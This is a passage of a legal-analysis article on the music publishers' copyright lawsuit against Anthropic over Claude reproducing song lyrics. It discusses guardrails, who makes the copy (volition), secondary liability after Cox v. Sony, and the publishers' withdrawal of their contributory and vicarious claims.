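The publishers say Anthropic adopted copyright guardrails only after they sued, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the refusal in Zhao's exhibits, which cited "copyright restrictions" and, according to Anthropic, predates the lawsuit. But the complaint's examples show that the early measures often failed.

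Before the publishers asked for an injunction, Anthropic offered to build guardrails covering all their songs, not just those named in the lawsuit. By Anthropic's account, the publishers replied that their catalog changed constantly and was hard to document fully, then sent a link to a public list of song titles without lyrics.

Anthropic and the publishers reached an agreement on December 30, 2024. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2024), Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails, apply them to future models, and investigate if the publishers reported that the guardrails were not working. The publishers can go to court if they are not satisfied. The public version of the agreement leaves out how the guardrails work.

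The agreement dealt with the half of the injunction request that concerned Claude's output. It did not settle whether Anthropic could keep training on the lyrics or who was responsible for lyrics Claude had already returned. PayAuthors reports that in September 2026 Anthropic cited an expert's finding that its current guardrails are "extremely effective". If they are, the publishers have less need for an injunction against future output, but they can still seek damages for past copies.

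### The publishers' replies

The publishers mainly reply that Anthropic, not its users, selected the lyrics for its training data and built the system that returned them. They say this meets the selection and instigation tests in *VHT*. They also cite *Bell v. Wilmott Storage Services* (2021), in which the Ninth Circuit repeated those tests in a case about a photograph on a website owner's server. In *Atari v. Redbubble* (2021), a case about a marketplace for products printed with users' designs, a court in Judge Lee's district said that steps a computer performs automatically are still volitional if the company designed its software to perform them for its own financial benefit.

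Read broadly, the *Redbubble* passage would make almost every automated service a direct infringer. That is hard to reconcile with *VHT*, and Judge Lee must follow *VHT* but not *Redbubble*. The selection argument is difficult for a different reason. Anthropic selected lyrics for training along with most of the public web, whereas Zillow's staff picked out particular photographs to display. The publishers can partly answer this with their evidence that Anthropic's reviewers preferred answers with accurate lyrics, because that was a choice about what Claude should return.

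As for the test prompts, the publishers argue that a defendant who delivers a copy to a plaintiff's investigator is still liable. They cite *Universal City Studios v. TickBox TV* (2018), about a device for streaming films and shows. The court treated an investigator's repeated access to the studios' content as sufficient evidence that the device's users had access too. This is a good answer to Anthropic's third premise, since ordinary users could presumably have received what the investigators received. It is a weak answer to the second, because evidence that people can get lyrics from Claude does not show who makes the copy.

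The publishers also argue that Anthropic's rule would be unfair to users. Under that rule, the person who prompts Claude always makes the copy, so someone who asks for an original song and unknowingly receives an existing one would be a direct infringer. The publishers say this would "penalize those users for infringements they never requested and could not control". The concern is serious because direct infringement does not require knowledge. Anthropic could respond that such a user did not cause the copy either, but then it would have to explain why its own system did not.

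According to PayAuthors, the publishers added in August 2026 that the guardrails show Anthropic controls Claude's output and therefore acts with volition. The guardrails do show that Anthropic can influence which kinds of text Claude returns, but failing to block a copy is not obviously the same as causing it. A rule that treated them as the same would give developers a reason not to build guardrails.

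### Three kinds of request

The two sides' tests give different answers depending on what the user asked for.

Suppose a user asks Claude for the lyrics to "Roar" and gets them. Under Anthropic's test, the user made the copy by choosing the song, just as Cablevision's customers chose a program. Under the publishers' test, Anthropic made it by selecting the lyric for training and building a system that returns it. Anthropic's argument is strongest here because the user asked for a particular lyric and the system supplied it. The publishers' evidence on all 499 works also comes from this kind of request, so they could lose much of their output claim if Judge Lee accepts the Cablevision analogy.

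In one example from the complaint, a user asked for a song about the death of Buddy Holly, and Claude responded with lines from Don McLean's "American Pie". The Cablevision analogy mostly fails here because the user asked for a song on a topic and the model produced the words of a particular one. The publishers have the better argument if the user was an ordinary one who did not expect "American Pie". An investigator who chose the topic to get that song is closer to someone who asked for it by name.

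**"New" lyrics.** If Claude writes a song that copies no protected words, volition does not matter because there is no copy. A song that mixes old lines with new ones is a harder case. If the user asked only for an original song, the user did not choose the old lines, which favors the publishers. Anthropic has a better argument if the user asked Claude to rework a named song, because the user chose the source. Even if Anthropic made the copy, it could still argue fair use, and Judge Lee has suggested that some "mash-ups" may qualify.

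Sorting outputs by the user's request would fit the causation test better than a ruling that the user always makes the copy or that Anthropic always does. Either ruling would be simpler to apply but would ignore the differences between requests. Sorting would require evidence about the prompt behind each output, so it may be difficult without a trial.

### No ruling yet on volition

Judge Lee has had little need to decide who makes the copy. Neither of Anthropic's motions to dismiss challenged the direct infringement count. She did not have to decide the question in the preliminary injunction ruling either, because the guardrails agreement already covered Claude's output.

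EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that the first October 2026 hearing covered Anthropic's use of lyrics in training and the claim that Claude can produce competing work. Law360's summaries of both hearings mention no comment by Judge Lee on volition. The judge's October 30 complaint about unclear categories of output is also relevant to volition, because who caused a copy may depend on what the user asked for.

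## Whether Anthropic answers for its users' infringement

Even if the user who wrote the prompt made the copy, Anthropic could have been liable for helping the user infringe or for profiting from the infringement. The publishers made both claims when they sued but dropped them in April 2026. That made the volition defense more useful to Anthropic, because it can now attribute a copy to a user without facing a claim based on the user's infringement.

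### What the publishers had to prove

Both claims required proof that a user had infringed. The contributory claim also required proof that Anthropic knew of the infringement and induced or materially contributed to it. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the Ninth Circuit adapted this test to online services. An operator can be liable if it knows that specific infringing material is available on its system and could take simple measures to prevent further damage, but continues to provide access.

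The vicarious claim did not require knowledge, only control over the infringing users and a direct financial interest in what they did.

Anthropic (2024) challenged both claims in its August motion to dismiss. It repeated its objection that the publishers' only examples came from their own prompts. It also argued that a general awareness that Claude might return lyrics was not knowledge of specific infringements. Finally, it asked how it could have known whether a particular request was authorized without notice from the publishers, since the requests in the complaint were authorized. This last argument is somewhat persuasive, although Anthropic could reasonably have assumed that very few people asking for the words to "Roar" had a license.

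Anthropic argued that charging for Claude in general did not give it a direct financial benefit from infringement. It said no one would plausibly pay for Claude to get lyrics that are free online.

### The dismissal of March 2025

Judge Lee dismissed both claims on March 26, 2025. She found that the publishers had described what unidentified users "can" do with Claude but had not clearly alleged that any of them had infringed, according to MLex's *Anthropic wins dismissal of US claims in copyright case* (2025). She also found that the publishers had not adequately alleged that Anthropic knew of such infringement.

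According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, the publishers appeared to acknowledge at the hearing that they or their investigators had written at least some of the prompts in the complaint. Judge Lee did not decide whether an investigator's prompt could count as infringement by a third party. The publishers' testing eventually produced matching lyrics for every work in the suit, but if those prompts did not count, the publishers would have needed evidence that ordinary users had obtained each song's lyrics. A sample of Claude's records was unlikely to supply that evidence.

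Judge Lee rejected Anthropic's argument on financial benefit, accepting that the publishers had alleged a direct one by saying that Anthropic is paid each time someone prompts Claude and each time Claude answers. The vicarious claim failed only because the publishers had not alleged a direct infringer. The judge gave them 30 days to amend their complaint but told them not to add new claims without permission.

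### Guardrails as evidence of knowledge

In their amended complaint, the publishers cited Anthropic's guardrails as evidence that it knew of its users' infringement. Anthropic moved to dismiss again, on narrower grounds. It challenged the contributory claim only on knowledge and the vicarious claim only on financial benefit, and it repeated the financial benefit argument to preserve it for appeal. It did not separately dispute that the publishers had now alleged direct infringement by users.

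In its October 6, 2025 order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California inferred knowledge of specific infringements from four allegations:

- Anthropic adopted guardrails before the lawsuit because it had detected specific instances of Claude returning the publishers' lyrics.
- While developing and improving the guardrails, Anthropic collected prompts and outputs that included those lyrics.
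- Whenever a user's request for the lyrics triggered a guardrail, Anthropic became aware of that prompt.
- In studying how people used Claude, Anthropic examined attempts to avoid the guardrails and cases where they had failed and Claude had produced infringing output.

A triggered guardrail is weak evidence on its own that Anthropic knew of infringement. If Claude refuses the request, the user gets no lyrics, so there is no infringing output. The alleged guardrail failures are more damaging because, in those cases, users are said to have received the lyrics and Anthropic to have later examined what happened.

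The publishers made five arguments about Anthropic's knowledge, and Judge Lee relied only on the one about guardrails. She found that it met the stricter standard of actual knowledge, so she did not decide whether having reason to know would be enough.

Anthropic replied that the allegations were "not true". But on a motion to dismiss, a judge generally has to assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide whether they support a plausible claim. Judge Lee said the court could consider Anthropic's account of the facts later.

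The judge did not find that Anthropic knew what its users were generating, although Complete Music Update's *Anthropic's own guardrails revive full copyright lawsuit from litigious music publishers* reported that she had ruled that the safety features "prove" it did. She did write in the order that Anthropic "had actual knowledge of specific acts of infringement", but that sentence begins "Based on these allegations".

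If the publishers had proved this theory, a developer that looked for infringement could have become liable for what it found. That would discourage monitoring, but only up to a point, because the law also treats willful blindness, meaning deliberate steps to avoid learning about specific infringements, as knowledge.

### Payment for each request

The vicarious claim also survived in October 2025. The publishers alleged that Anthropic "is paid every time" end users request their lyrics and again when its API returns them, and that the lyrics draw customers to Claude. Judge Lee found these allegations sufficient and noted that Anthropic did not dispute any other element of the claim.

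The payment allegation is more convincing than the allegation that lyrics attract customers. It connects Anthropic's revenue to particular copies, although Anthropic would presumably earn as much from a request for a recipe of the same length. To show that lyrics attract customers, the publishers argued partly that Claude would be less popular without the large body of text that includes their songs. Almost anyone whose writing was in the training data could make the same argument, so it is poor evidence that people pay for Claude because of these lyrics.

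### The Supreme Court's decision in Cox v. Sony

Less than six months later, the Supreme Court changed the test for contributory infringement. Record companies and music publishers had sued Cox, an internet service provider, because its subscribers shared songs without permission. A monitoring company had notified Cox of more than 160,000 instances of apparent infringement, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). A jury had found Cox liable for willful contributory infringement in the case, which covered 10,017 works.

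The Supreme Court reversed on March 25, 2026. It held that a service provider is contributorily liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it.

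Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices, according to Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn’t Enough* (2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but not the narrower test. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) reports that Sotomayor would have kept liability for material contribution.

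This was a serious problem for the publishers' contributory claim. Judge Lee had accepted that they adequately alleged knowledge, but after *Cox* they would also have needed to show that Anthropic intended people to use Claude to infringe. The guardrails would now help Anthropic, because a company that tries to block lyrics does not appear to encourage people to copy them. The publishers could have cited their evidence that Anthropic's reviewers preferred answers with accurate lyrics, but that evidence concerns how Anthropic refined Claude and does not show that it urged users to infringe. Claude also has many other uses, so it is hard to describe as a service tailored to infringement.

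*Cox* did not change the test for vicarious infringement. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had already overturned the jury's vicarious infringement verdict, and the Supreme Court's holding concerned contributory liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026). The Fourth Circuit had reasoned that Cox's subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed. The publishers could have argued that Anthropic's API is different, since they alleged that it charges for each request. That argument would have been harder to make about people who pay a flat monthly fee for Claude.

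### The publishers drop both claims

The publishers told Anthropic on April 19, 2026 that they would drop both secondary claims, according to Concord Music Group's *Publishers’ Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026). They asked Anthropic to agree to a dismissal with prejudice, which would bar them from bringing the same claims again. Anthropic had not agreed by the next day, when the publishers filed their notice. They said they would ask for permission to amend the complaint if Anthropic continued to refuse.

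Anthropic filed its own summary judgment motion that day. According to PayAuthors, Anthropic asked the judge to rule in its favor on the claims, noting that the publishers had dropped them the night before.

By May 21, the secondary claims had been dismissed with prejudice, as the publishers wanted, and the publishers had filed a second amended complaint without them, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music v. Anthropic I Second Amended Complaint* (2026). No separate ruling on Anthropic's request for judgment had been reported by early November. The dismissal gives Anthropic much of what a judgment would have, but it includes no finding that users did not infringe or that Anthropic was unaware of any infringement.

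The publishers' notice gives no reason for the withdrawal. Wieduwilt, in *Music publishers drop vicarious claim against Anthropic after Cox ruling*, attributes it to the Supreme Court's decision but quotes no explanation from the publishers. The timing fits, since the publishers told Anthropic they were withdrawing the claim 25 days after the ruling. But *Cox* better explains dropping the contributory claim than the vicarious one. The difficulty of proving that ordinary users had infringed each song would have weakened both claims.

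The publishers filed their summary judgment motion two days before *Cox*, and it covered only direct infringement and fair use. They had good reason to leave the contributory claim for trial because Anthropic's knowledge was in dispute, so the motion's scope does not show that they had decided to abandon the other claims.

### What the withdrawal does to the volition defense

The withdrawal changes what happens if Anthropic persuades Judge Lee that it did not make a particular copy:

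| Who made the copy | With the secondary claims | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic is directly liable unless the copying was fair use | The same |
| An ordinary user | Anthropic is liable if the user infringed and the publishers prove a secondary claim | Anthropic is not liable in this suit |
| The publishers' investigator | Anthropic is liable only if the prompt counts as a third party's infringement and the publishers prove a secondary claim | Anthropic is not liable in this suit |

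Before April 2026, the volition defense carried a risk for Anthropic, because arguing that users make the copies helped the publishers identify the direct infringers they needed for their secondary claims. Anthropic limited that risk by saying that the only users shown to have obtained the lyrics were working for the publishers. Evidence that ordinary users had also obtained them could have weakened that argument, although some of those users might have had their own fair use defenses.

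With the secondary claims gone, Anthropic no longer risks liability in this suit for its users' infringement. If Judge Lee rules that a user who asks Claude for the lyrics to "Roar" makes the copy, the publishers have no remaining infringement claim against Anthropic for that output. They could still sue users, but they would have to identify thousands of them, each of whom might have copied only a song or two.

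A judge might hesitate to adopt a rule with that result. In *Cartoon Network*, the court treated Cablevision's customers as the makers of their recordings, but it observed that contributory liability could still protect copyright owners. *Cox* has weakened that protection. The publishers could argue that judges should now be more reluctant to find that a company's customers, rather than the company, made a copy.

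Anthropic has a good answer. Who caused a copy does not depend on which other claims the copyright owner keeps, and *Cox* did not force the publishers to drop their vicarious liability claim.

The publishers now cite the guardrails as evidence of volition, to support their direct claim. They would have made a similar argument about supervision for vicarious infringement, but that claim also requires a direct financial interest. If the ability to block a copy were enough to make Anthropic its maker, the publishers could recover for direct infringement on much the same facts as their abandoned claim, without having to prove a financial interest.

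The publishers have kept more options in their second suit. Wieduwilt reports that they dropped their vicarious claim in that suit without prejudice, so they may be able to bring it back. Their remaining contributory claim there concerns torrenting, not lyrics in Claude's answers. If Anthropic wins on volition in the first suit, the publishers could cite that ruling in the second to argue that Claude's users are direct infringers.

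The publishers would still need evidence that users had obtained the songs. In August 2026, Anthropic objected that the second complaint gave no example of Claude reproducing any of them, according to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026).
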